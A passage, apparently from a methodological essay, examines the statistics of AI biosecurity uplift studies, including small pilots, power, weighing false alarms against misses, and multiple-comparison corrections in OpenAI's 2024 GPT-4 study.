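(The paper's text mentions only one extra success in the control arm at the second attempt, but its table of individual results shows two, which fits the total of three.)

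The gap was widest at the first attempt, but even that is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped. If ChatGPT made no difference, at least three of the four successes would fall in the AI arm 26% of the time by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −16 to +73 percentage points. With one success in the control arm, the result would have been significant only if all five people in the AI arm had finished. If one novice in five can finish without AI, a study of this size would miss the effect about a quarter of the time even if AI made success certain.

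The results after two attempts are harder to interpret because of the expert help. Four people in the control arm needed a second attempt, compared with two in the AI arm, so the control arm probably got more human advice. That may be one reason the gap shrank.

The individual results also show where participants had difficulty, which a significance test on the number of finishers would not take into account. Over both attempts, participants failed a day's work nine times, eight of them on the second day, when they had to grow the altered bacteria and start them making the protein. Everyone who reached the third day completed it, although the final test failed to confirm the protein for two of the seven finishers.

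### Where the AI got in the way

While designing their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and audio as well as text, because they expected untrained people to prefer being shown and told what to do. Volunteers found it distracting. Some disliked its voice or complained that it interrupted them with questions, and setting up a camera with a good view of the bench was awkward. Most ended up relying on the text.

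This version's answers also included invented details about the equipment, such as repeated instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The researchers called this the "red-button" problem. Switching to o1 seemed to fix it, but participants then reported that the answers were too detailed and that sifting through them slowed the work.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a novice using a chatbot to operate a machine is a likely point of failure, and so a point where developers could intervene. A model could, for instance, refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. The pilot didn't test such a refusal, and it might not achieve much. Suppliers publish protocols online, where the control arm was free to read them, and students and technicians need the same help as an attacker. Still, looking only at the success rates of 20% and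 60% would not have led anyone to consider this safeguard.

### What a few closely watched cases can establish

One case is enough to show that something can happen. Once AI has sent a single volunteer looking for a button that doesn't exist, we know that it can mislead novices in this way, and further cases would not make this more certain. Likewise, one case of a chatbot spotting a mistake that a novice had missed shows that it can help in that way. Gupta and colleagues similarly value red teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangerous behaviour, because it finds failure modes and "existence proofs" of dangerous capabilities. They add that it gives no stable basis for judging whether the model helps non-experts in general.

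Close observation can also suggest why something happened, which helps in predicting whether it will last. Hong and colleagues could not tell how much of the Active Site result was due to models being less useful at the bench than benchmarks implied, and how much to novices not knowing how to prompt them. On computer-based tasks, Zhang found that novices with AI often did worse than the AI did alone, so their final answers did not reflect all the help available. Someone watching the participants might see whether they asked the wrong question, ignored a correct answer or trusted a false one.

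These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the models gave false answers, the next model may fix the problem. If people asked poor questions, practice may fix it without a new model. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might get little from AI at first but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use it a few years after release. A success rate measured today covers only current use, but knowing why people failed helps to predict later use.

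A handful of cases can't show how often something occurs. Observing five people will almost certainly reveal a problem that half of all users have, but probably not one that affects one user in fifty. A handful of cases also can't show that AI caused a difference in success, because a participant who finishes after good advice from a chatbot might have found the same advice on a website. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a study whose comparison between arms is unsound can describe what happened but not what AI access caused.

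*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) is a good example of staying within these limits. It describes a 100-minute session in which 12 researchers carried out tasks with AI and nobody worked without it, and it claims only to generate hypotheses. It also names findings that would count against its explanation. For example, it attributes the group's difficulties to the tools, but says this would look less likely if practice or better facilitation alone solved them.

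### Whether to give up on power

Romero-Severson and colleagues think uplift studies in general, not just small ones, should not aim for statistical power, because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

Neither reason is convincing. Researchers assign people at random because people differ, and when they differ more, the study needs a larger sample. A developer about to release a model also needs something close to a yes-or-no answer. When Amazon's study confirmed uplift for radiological weapons, the company added safeguards and retested the model before deploying it widely. Observation could have helped the company choose the safeguards, but it also needed a rule for deciding whether to add them.

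The Los Alamos researchers acknowledge that, all else being equal, a large study is more likely to capture important interactions between people and AI, and that the lack of an objectively best size doesn't make small studies sufficient. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that the AI arm should have at least as many people as one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failed attempt. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that is at least 100 people, 20 times as many as in their pilot. The rule is hard to justify, because an attacker's persistence is different from the chance that AI helps. But by this rule, observing properly could take more people than the Active Site trial had in its AI arm.

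### How others may misread a small study

Researchers may be careful about the limits of their own pilot, but they can't control how other people quote it. In a comparison of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues label the Los Alamos pilot "underpowered" but list an eight-person laboratory study by Anthropic, which reported no statistical methods, as "No evidence of uplift". If that study had four people in each arm, the only significant result in favour of AI would have been four successes against none, so it would probably have found no evidence of uplift even if the AI had helped a great deal.

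People could also exaggerate the danger. A journalist could truthfully write in a headline that three times as many novices succeeded with ChatGPT as without it in the Los Alamos pilot. The pilot's paper correctly describes the results as consistent with uplift, but they are just as consistent with no uplift.

In the STREAM reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues accept that small studies can provide valuable information, but they want reports to make clear what an uplift experiment "does and doesn't have sufficient power to show". The Los Alamos paper does this in part by acknowledging that the study was underpowered. A fuller statement would include the study's chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 60%, which was about 14%. However, STREAM includes this rule only as provisional guidance in an appendix. Its 28 formal criteria are about benchmarks, so a developer could satisfy all of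 them without reporting what its uplift study was able to detect.

Observers can also be biased. Someone who expects a chatbot to invent instructions will notice when it does, and may pay less attention to a control participant who is lost on a confusing website. Paskov and colleagues point out that participants can't be kept from knowing whether they have AI, and anyone watching them work will know as well. Hiding from graders which group each participant was in solves part of the problem. In the Los Alamos pilot, passing depended mostly on overnight growth and a laboratory test, which left little room for opinion, but the accounts of what confused or annoyed people had no such check.

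Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend having several observers take notes independently, and recording what participants do and type instead of guessing what they think. Researchers can also publish the raw record. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 papers by hand or with AI agents, released detailed logs of both kinds of session as a partial remedy for bias. As a further safeguard, researchers could list the types of mistake in advance and count them in both arms. The Los Alamos paper reports no such counts, so readers can't tell whether websites misled the control arm as often as ChatGPT misled the AI arm.

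### Using a pilot to plan a larger trial

Small observational studies are useful even to researchers who insist on significance tests. Several experts told McCaslin and colleagues that trying out a task and revising it before recruiting many people catches problems early. The Los Alamos researchers dropped the distracting version of ChatGPT after doing this. They also learned that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, because most of the control arm eventually finished. They suggest making such a task harder by limiting the time or the materials.

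A pilot also produces a list of steps and shows which ones stop people. Nearly all the failures came on the second day, so a later trial could score each part of that day separately. It could also give people who fail one step a fresh starting point for the next, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. Their pilot didn't do this, so only four of the ten people reached the third day on their first attempt.

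The numbers from a tiny pilot are much less useful. If one of five control participants succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 0.5% to 72%. The sample size needed for a later trial varies widely across that range, as the table shows for a trial with 80% power to detect a doubling of the success rate.

| True success rate without AI | People per arm needed to detect a doubling |
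|---|---|
| 5% | about 340 |
| 20% | about 62 |
| 40% | about 16 |

It is unclear which baseline to take from the pilot. The control arm's success rate was 20% at the first attempt, 60% after two attempts and 40% as measured by the laboratory test, and novices without an expert nearby might do worse on all three. A wrong baseline can undermine a trial, as it did the Active Site trial. Estimating a 20% success rate to within 10 percentage points takes a control arm of about 60 people, more than the OpenAI 2024 study had.

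Estimates of variance from small pilots are also poor. If a pilot splits ten people between two arms and their scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate. The required sample size is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a trial planned with 50 people per arm might need anywhere from 23 to 184 per arm. If researchers used such pilots to plan trials with 80% power, about one trial in five would have less than 60% power.

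Using the pilot's estimate of the effect would be worse still. If researchers took the rise from 20% to 60% at face value, they would recruit about 16 people per arm. If AI raised success only to 40%, they would have at best a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. It is safer to use the pilot to choose the task and the steps, then check that the planned trial would have enough power over a wide range of baselines.

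Romero-Severson and colleagues also want to use observation to design cheaper tests. They propose that a consortium run one or more large uplift studies, find exactly where AI helps people, and recreate those moments in video, audio and text so that developers can test every new model on them. However, this benchmark would measure only the AI's part of the exchange, and researchers would have to keep updating it with new human studies as people learned to ask better questions.

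## Choosing error rates when a missed effect could be catastrophic

The four views disagree about which mistake is worse. Someone who insists on a superiority test caps the false alarm rate and accepts whatever miss rate the sample size leaves. Someone who wants proof that uplift is below a margin does the reverse. OpenAI raised the problem after its 2024 study, in which GPT-4 increased experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and students' by 0.25. Neither difference was significant after a correction for testing many outcomes, and such corrections raise the miss rate. OpenAI noted that many statistical methods aim to prevent false alarms, but argued that misses are "potentially much more costly" in evaluations of model risk because they make a test less reliable as a tripwire, a signal that a model needs caution and further testing. It didn't say how much worse misses are, or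 what error rates should follow.

### A rule for weighing the two errors

Suppose there are only two possibilities: the model gives no uplift, or it gives uplift of a known size. The developer can raise the alarm or stay silent, and a correct decision costs nothing. The expected cost of raising the alarm is the cost of a false alarm times the probability that there is no uplift. The expected cost of staying silent is the cost of a miss times the probability that there is uplift. Comparing the two gives a simple rule:

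raise the alarm if the likelihood ratio > (prior odds against uplift) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the AI gives uplift, divided by their probability if it doesn't. With a 20% prior probability of uplift, the odds against it are 4 to 1. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the developer should therefore raise the alarm only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 4. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 4/20, or 0.2. The developer should then raise the alarm even if the data are four times as probable without uplift as with it, which is a ratio of 0.25.

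For average scores that follow a bell curve, the rule becomes a minimum lead for the AI arm:

smallest lead that triggers the alarm = δ/2 + (SE²/δ) × ln(k),

where δ is the uplift the researchers are looking for, SE is the standard error of the difference and k is the right-hand side of the rule. If k is 1, the threshold is halfway between no effect and δ. Costs and priors shift it from there, but by less in a larger study because SE² is smaller. The table gives the resulting error rates for an uplift of 0.5 standard deviations and a 20% prior.

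| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | False alarm rate, 25 per arm | Miss rate, 25 per arm | False alarm rate, 150 per arm | Miss rate, 150 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 46% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 5 times | 22% | 16% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 20 times | 51% | 4% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 100 times | 83% | 0.3% | 8% | 0.2% |

With 25 people per arm, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best false alarm rate happens to be about the conventional 5%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the developer should raise the alarm whenever the AI arm scores higher at all, and a harmless model will trigger it half the time. Such a study barely guides the decision, because the developer would have raised the alarm without any data, and an alarm from the study raises the probability of uplift only from 20% to 32%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the probability to about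 2%. With 150 people per arm and a miss still 20 times as bad, an alarm raises the probability to 87%.

The rule also applies to finished trials. Suppose that before the Active Site trial, someone thought there was a 20% chance that AI doubled novices' success rate, and otherwise expected no effect. The result, four successes with AI and five without, is about 2.6 times as probable under no effect as under a doubling, if we give each hypothesis the success rates that best fit the data. The chance of a doubling therefore falls from 20% to about 9%. They should still raise the alarm if they think missing a doubling would be more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

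### Where the argument comes from

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) proved that, for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, a test based on the likelihood ratio has the lowest miss rate for any given false alarm rate. The proof doesn't determine which false alarm rate to choose. They had written in *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* (1928) that tests "give no final verdict" but help the person using them to reach one. Lakens (2019) quotes Neyman as still advising in 1957 that the false alarm rate should depend on circumstances that vary between problems.

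Researchers mostly set error rates by convention. According to *Introduction to JustifyAlpha* (Lakens and Maier, 2025), psychologists who aim for a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate are treating a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss. This is inefficient if the two errors are equally bad. In the paper's example of 2,000 studies with 64 people per group, 1,000 studies test for a real effect of 0.5 standard deviations and 1,000 test for an effect that doesn't exist. The conventional 5% threshold produces 50 false alarms and 200 misses. Raising it to 10% produces 100 false alarms and 122 misses, which is 28 fewer errors with the same number of participants.

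Philosophers reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists accept or reject hypotheses and so must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than they would for a claim that would do little harm if wrong. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

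A common reply is that scientists can report a probability and let policymakers decide, without accepting or rejecting anything themselves, as supporters of Bayesian uplift studies recommend. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but maintains that scientists who advise on policy still have to make value judgements for practical reasons. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues against keeping values out of science altogether. In an uplift study, researchers make such judgements before anyone calculates a probability. For instance, when they set the pass mark for a task, a strict mark makes them more likely to overlook people who nearly succeeded, while a lenient one makes a false alarm more likely.

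*Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* (Mudge, Baker and colleagues, 2012) turned the idea into a procedure. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, then find the false alarm rate that minimises the average of the two error rates, weighted by how serious each error is and, where known, by the prior probabilities. The paper warns that a fixed 5% threshold would let companies that extract natural resources run environmental studies too small to detect anything but extreme damage. Uplift studies have a problem close to this one. But Mudge and colleagues would treat the two errors as equally serious unless there is a strong reason not to, so their procedure doesn't by itself support OpenAI's remark.

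In 2018, a large group of other researchers proposed a stricter default threshold for claims of new discoveries, 0.5% instead of 5%. The guidelines for AI trials later adopted this standard for novel claims. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided test at 0.5% would miss an uplift of 0.5 standard deviations 79% of the time. Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, replied that 0.5% is as arbitrary as 5%, and that keeping 80% power would take 88% more participants in a one-sided test. They want researchers to justify their threshold before collecting data, ideally by weighing costs and benefits. The supporters of 0.5% said that it was a standard for claiming discoveries and not for policy, which narrows the disagreement. A developer could accept their threshold for announcing that a model gives uplift and still add safeguards on weaker evidence.

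### What drug approval suggests

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on the costs comes from medicine. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the false alarm rate that regulators should accept for drugs against 25 deadly diseases. A false alarm here means approving a useless drug with side effects, and a miss means rejecting a drug that works. The best rate was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual 2.5%, but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

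Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in the working paper behind that article. They estimated the severity of each disease from national data on deaths and disability, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05 and the side effects of medical treatment 0.07. Rejecting a working drug for pancreatic cancer therefore counted as about ten times as harmful per patient as approving a useless one. They also let trial size vary, and counted both the harm to patients who took a useless drug during the trial and the harm from delaying a good one.

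The result supports OpenAI's general point that the threshold should depend on what is at stake, but it doesn't show that small uplift studies can give a useful answer once the threshold is loose. The best pancreatic cancer trial had 1,027 patients per arm and would miss an effective drug only about 1% of the time. Its designers could tolerate many false alarms and still learn a lot, even though they were looking for an effect of only an eighth of a standard deviation.

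Regulators haven't adopted such thresholds as their usual rule. Even the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials lists calibrating a trial to its false alarm rate as the first approach to design, a choice that *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) criticizes.

### Can anyone know the costs?

Critics can object that the ratio of harm from a miss to harm from a false alarm would be invented in an uplift study. Montazerhodjat and Lo had death and disability statistics, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks for estimating the harm from a miss. The ratio would also depend on who supplied it. A developer loses customers after a false alarm, while the public bears most of the harm from a miss, so the two could honestly choose very different ratios.

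Keeping the 5% threshold also implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, and that ratio changes with sample size. In the example with a 20% prior, 5% is the best false alarm rate with 25 people per arm if the two errors are about equally bad. With 150 per arm, misses are already so rare that 5% is the best rate only if a miss is about 38 times as bad as a false alarm. *Evidence that study-specific optimal α levels offer substantial benefits over using α=0.05* (2012), a follow-up to Mudge and colleagues' work, found the same inconsistency in Canada's programme for monitoring environmental effects. As with a margin, researchers should state the ratio before the study and show how the decision would change under other ratios.

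### Very large harms and very small probabilities

Treating the harm from a miss as almost unlimited, because it could lead to a pandemic, makes the data irrelevant. The same reasoning would justify raising the alarm about search engines and biology textbooks. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, a developer with 25 people per arm should raise the alarm unless the AI arm does at least 0.63 standard deviations *worse*. A harmless model would then trigger the alarm 99% of the time. If a miss is a million times as bad, even a developer with 150 people per arm would raise the alarm for a harmless model 76% of the time.

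The cost of a miss is the cost of the catastrophe multiplied by the increase in its probability that the alarm would have prevented. This is smaller than the cost of the catastrophe itself because most missed uplift would never lead to one, since few people attempt such attacks and other obstacles stop them. As a rough guide, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues would raise their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 by about half a percentage point if a later trial found an uplift of 20 points. If such an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, the expected cost of a miss is about $5 billion. A ratio of 20 between the costs of a miss and a false alarm would then be right if a false alarm cost $250 million.

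This estimate is crude because it assumes that safeguards would remove all the added risk, and because an outbreak could cost far more than $1 trillion. But it turns a dispute about unlimited harm into one about quantities that people can estimate and criticise. I would trust a ratio built this way more than one chosen because the worst case is frightening.

A false positive can also do harm. A model that helps an attacker in the lab may also help people develop vaccines or detect outbreaks, so restricting it needlessly could lead to deaths as well as financial losses. If AI becomes more useful to science, false positives and missed effects will both do more harm, and it isn't obvious whether the ratio between those harms will rise or fall.

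### When alarms lose credibility

OpenAI worried about misses because they make tripwires unreliable, but false alarms do that too. With 25 people per arm, a 20% prior probability of a real effect, and a miss treated as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, about 68% of alarms would be false. After a few false alarms, engineers and regulators might reasonably stop responding, and the next real warning would have the same effect as a miss.

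The decision rule can account for lost credibility by including it in the loss assigned to a false alarm, which raises the threshold. How much to add depends on what the developer announces. If the developer says that the model helps people build weapons, retracting the claim after a larger study finds nothing would be embarrassing. The developer would have nothing to retract if it had said only that the first study could not rule out a worrying effect and that it was running a larger one.

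### Different thresholds for different responses

So far we have assumed that the developer can only raise a single alarm, but in practice it can order more tests, add safeguards or withhold the model, and the loss from a mistake differs for each. Restated to cover all three, the rule is that the developer should act if the probability of uplift exceeds 1/(1 + R), where R is the loss from wrongly failing to act divided by the loss from acting needlessly. The ratios in this table are invented, and the last column again assumes 25 people per arm, a 20% prior and a possible uplift of 0.5 standard deviations.

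| Response | R | Act if the probability of uplift exceeds | Lead needed by the AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a larger trial | 20 | 5% | Any lead |
| Add safeguards | 5 | 17% | 0.21 standard deviations |
| Withhold the model | 1 | 50% | 0.47 standard deviations |

*Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* explores testing one hypothesis at several thresholds instead of searching for a single best one. This makes weak evidence from uplift studies much more useful. Suppose a developer follows every alarm from a 25-per-arm study with a new study of 150 people per arm, using the thresholds for when a miss is treated as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Both studies would flag a harmless model only about 2% of the time, and the two-step process would miss a model with an uplift of 0.5 standard deviations about 4% of the time. However, half of all harmless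 models would need the larger study.

Graded responses work best when the developer can reverse them, so releasing a model's weights, which can't be undone, calls for stronger evidence of safety. In his essay for METR, Righetti distinguishes when a developer should start building safeguards from when they must work reliably. Because safeguards take months to build, he wants developers to start before a trial shows an urgent need. Using them early would also let developers find and fix needless refusals, so later false alarms would do less harm.

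"More testing" could become a way to put off safeguards indefinitely. A developer could prevent this by committing in advance to add the safeguards if the larger trial has not produced results by a set date.

### What would narrow the disagreement

Developers could reasonably estimate the losses from a false alarm by measuring how many legitimate questions their filters block and what the filters cost to build and run. The prior, which is how often the effects that researchers look for are real, is harder to estimate. *The quest for an optimal alpha* (Miller and Ulrich, 2019) shows that the best threshold depends on features of the research area, including this prior. Researchers could begin to estimate it by repeating a sample of small uplift studies on a larger scale. Estimates of the harm from a missed effect will probably continue to rely on expert forecasts.

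People don't have to agree on an exact ratio, however, if the result is clear enough. Suppose everyone accepts the 20% prior, but their views of a miss range from equally as bad as a false alarm to 100 times as bad. With 25 people per arm, they would disagree about what to do after any result between −0.27 and +0.47 standard deviations, and a study of a harmless model would have a 78% chance of producing a result in that range. With 150 per arm, they would disagree only between +0.16 and +0.29, and the chance would fall to 7%.

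## Testing many outcomes in one study

The error rates discussed so far apply to a single test. Most uplift studies measure several outcomes, and each additional one adds another chance of a false positive. Researchers can compensate by setting a stricter threshold for each test, but that makes real uplift harder to detect. In the OpenAI 2024 study, the choice of threshold determined whether the main result was significant.

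### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people from each group to the AI arm. In that arm, the experts used the version of GPT-4 that answers dangerous questions, and the students used the standard version, which refused at least once in about 10% of their conversations.

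Participants did five written tasks in random order, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. A typical task took 20 to 30 minutes, and all but two of the 100 finished in time. A specialist who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. A second specialist checked the scores. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult they found it. Five metrics on five tasks in two cohorts make 50 comparisons.

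GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. OpenAI cautions that completeness may have risen because chatbots write long answers, so people using one may have written down more of what they found. Innovation scores were low in every group, and there were no clear differences in time or difficulty.

OpenAI compared the arms with one-sided t-tests for each metric, task and cohort. None of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. But OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test, since no correction would have been needed.

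The footnote doesn't specify which cohort it refers to. With 25 people per arm, a gain of 0.25 points is significant at 5% only if the standard deviation of participants' average scores is below about 0.5 points, which would be very small on a ten-point scale. For a gain of 0.88 points, the standard deviation can be as large as 1.9. The footnote therefore probably refers to the experts, or to both cohorts together.

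### How a correction raises the minimum detectable effect

Testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false alarm, a problem statisticians call multiplicity. If GPT-4 had no effect on anything, 50 independent tests at 5% would have a 92% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Outcomes measured on the same people are usually correlated, which lowers this figure. If every pair of outcomes within a cohort had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 60%. In *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the FDA calculates that a drug trial with ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of falsely favouring the drug, has about a 22% chance of at least one such error.

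The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, each p-value must be below 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% however the outcomes are correlated. In the example with correlations of 0.5, the chance would be between 3% and 4%, so the correction would be only somewhat stricter than necessary.

The correction also reduces power. OpenAI doesn't state how many tests it corrected for, so the table covers several possible numbers of tests for a study with 25 people per arm.

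| Tests corrected for | What they could cover | Threshold for each test | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One primary outcome | 5% | 0.70 |
| 5 | Accuracy on each task, one cohort | 1% | 0.90 |
| 10 | Accuracy on each task, both cohorts | 0.5% | 0.97 |
| 25 | Every metric and task, one cohort | 0.2% | 1.05 |
| 50 | Every metric and task, both cohorts | 0.1% | 1.11 |

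If OpenAI corrected for all 50, its chance of detecting an effect of 0.70 standard deviations on any particular task fell from 80% to about 27%. Restoring the 80% would have taken about 63 people per arm. With this correction, every added metric makes a gain in accuracy harder to detect, even a metric that has little to do with danger, such as self-rated difficulty. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could therefore get one by adding metrics.

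### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI shouldn't have applied the Bonferroni correction. He thinks it is meant for studies in which researchers try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one succeeds. This study had one obvious question, which was whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. Marcus would have combined the accuracy scores and run a single t-test, which would have been significant according to OpenAI's footnote.

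Marcus is right that total accuracy fits the purpose of the study better than 50 separate tests do. But a single composite controls false alarms only if researchers choose it in advance, and OpenAI's account names no primary outcome. After seeing the data, someone could reasonably choose total accuracy or total completeness, among experts or among students, which makes four possible tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 19%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* accepts a composite as the primary outcome if researchers preregister it and justify how they weight its parts. Marcus's proposed follow-up, with a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test, is close to this standard.

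The footnote is therefore suggestive evidence that GPT-4 helped, but a summary can overstate or understate it. Walsh writes that the results would have been significant without the correction, although OpenAI claims this only for total accuracy. Gupta and colleagues, in their table of earlier studies, record only that the uplift was not significant after correction. Vaccaro and colleagues want corrections in uplift studies to be lenient because strict ones can hide real risks, and they ask researchers to report both raw and corrected p-values. Reporting both would have helped here, because OpenAI's footnote gives no p-value for total accuracy.

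Marcus's second argument is weaker. When OpenAI counted the experts who scored at least 8 out of 10, the AI arm was ahead on all five tasks. Marcus compares this to five coin tosses that all come up tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance (3.1%), and concludes that the result is significant "even by that crude measure".

The same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent like coin tosses. If random assignment happened to put more of the able experts in the AI arm, that arm would tend to lead on every task, even if GPT-4 had no effect. The AI arm would lead on all five by chance about 10% of the time if the correlation between tasks were 0.3, and one time in six if it were 0.5. Marcus also quotes a friend who was impressed that nine of ten comparisons favoured GPT-4. The chance of at least nine is 1.1% if the comparisons are independent, but about 8% if the five tasks in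 each cohort have a correlation of 0.5.

OpenAI ran a better test of the same data by counting each expert's high scores and comparing the totals between arms, which accounts for the correlation between an expert's scores on different tasks. The difference wasn't significant. Marcus also points to one task on which four experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with one without it. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 17% for that result, before any correction for picking the most striking of five tasks.

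### Alternatives to Bonferroni

To compare the main alternatives, suppose a study with 25 people per arm measures accuracy on five tasks, and the one-sided p-values for tasks 1 to 5 are 1.8%, 4.5%, 30%, 0.6% and 1.2%.

| Method | Tasks on which the study declares uplift |
|---|---|
| No correction | 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
| Bonferroni | 4 |
| Holm | 4 and 5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 1, 4 and 5 |
| Fixed order, from task 1 to task 5 | 1 and 2 |

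Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold each time one passes. The smallest must be below 1% (5% divided by five), the next below 1.25% (5% divided by four), and so on until one fails. This gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results, so researchers have little reason to prefer Bonferroni when they only want to know which results are significant. Holm's method wouldn't have changed OpenAI's conclusion, though, because its first step is the Bonferroni test, and it stops there if no result passes.

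Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of declared effects that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm. With five tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 1%, the second with 2%, the third with 3% and so on, then accepts every result up to the last one that passes. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) describes an experiment that tested 25 combinations of human and AI personality traits for each outcome. The researchers chose this method because they wanted to describe a pattern of effects, and Bonferroni would have reduced power too much. The method would also suit a developer listing tasks that may need safeguards, where an occasional mistake is tolerable.

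In fixed-order testing, researchers rank the outcomes beforehand and test each at the full 5%, stopping at the first nonsignificant result. This works well when one outcome clearly matters most. With the ranking in the example, the nonsignificant result on task 3 prevents the study from declaring uplift on tasks 4 and 5, even though they have the smallest p-values. *A general approach to construct powerful tests for intersections of one-sided null-hypotheses* (2025) lists fallback procedures as another popular choice. These reserve part of the 5% for later outcomes and, when a result is significant, add that outcome's share to the next one's. If each task started with 1%, a fallback procedure would declare uplift on tasks 4 and 5.

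The same paper develops a multivariate test that combines several one-sided hypotheses and lets researchers give more weight to the important ones. A significant result shows that the AI helped with at least one task, but not which one.

Researchers could also fit a hierarchical model with partial pooling, as Hong and colleagues did for the Active Site data. In the invented study, the observed effects on tasks 3 and 4 would be about 0.15 and 0.71 standard deviations. If task scores had a correlation of 0.5, pooling would move these to about 0.45 and 0.55, by a rough calculation. This protects against taking one lucky result at face value, but it could hide a task on which the AI really gives little help.

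### What averaging the tasks gains

A composite replaces the five tests with one. It also reduces noise, because a participant's good luck on one task partly cancels bad luck on another. If each task's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and every pair of tasks has a correlation of ρ, then

standard deviation of the average of five scores = √((1 + 4ρ)/5).

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.77. The next table shows the smallest gain that a study with 25 people per arm would have an 80% chance of detecting, assuming the AI raised scores by the same amount on every task.

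| Correlation between tasks | Standard deviation of the average | Smallest detectable gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Testing the five tasks separately with a Bonferroni correction would require a gain of 0.90 on any given task to have the same chance of detecting it. In the invented study, the composite's p-value would be just under 1% if the correlation were 0.5.

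Averaging is a poor choice if the AI helps with only one task. The gain on that task would have to be about 2.7 standard deviations to show up reliably in the average, three times what the Bonferroni test requires. The choice of metrics matters too. The friend whom Marcus quotes proposed measuring the overall boost from AI with a weighted sum. If OpenAI had put all five of its metrics into such a sum, the completeness scores might have rewarded long answers, and the innovation scores, which were low for nearly everyone, would have added mostly noise.

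### Why the Active Site trial didn't adjust

Hong and colleagues had one primary outcome, completing all three core tasks, so their main conclusion needed no correction. Their secondary outcomes were success at growing cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. They tested each at the 5% level without adjustment, explaining that each reflects "a distinct laboratory skill" and that adjusting would be overly conservative.

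A general argument in Rubin (2026), *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, supports this choice. A claim about one particular skill can be a false alarm in only one way, so its false alarm rate is 5% however many other skills the study tests. The combined rate applies to the claim that AI improved at least one of the skills. Rubin contrasts this with the error statistical approach, in which the error rate depends on everything the researchers did, so someone who runs many tests and reports only the significant one must use the combined rate.

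Rubin's argument is most persuasive when researchers report every test, as Hong and colleagues did for these outcomes, because readers can then make their own correction. Drug regulators are stricter. The FDA wants to limit false favourable conclusions across all primary and secondary outcomes. According to an FDA summary, only exploratory outcomes are exempt, and these generally don't support definitive conclusions.

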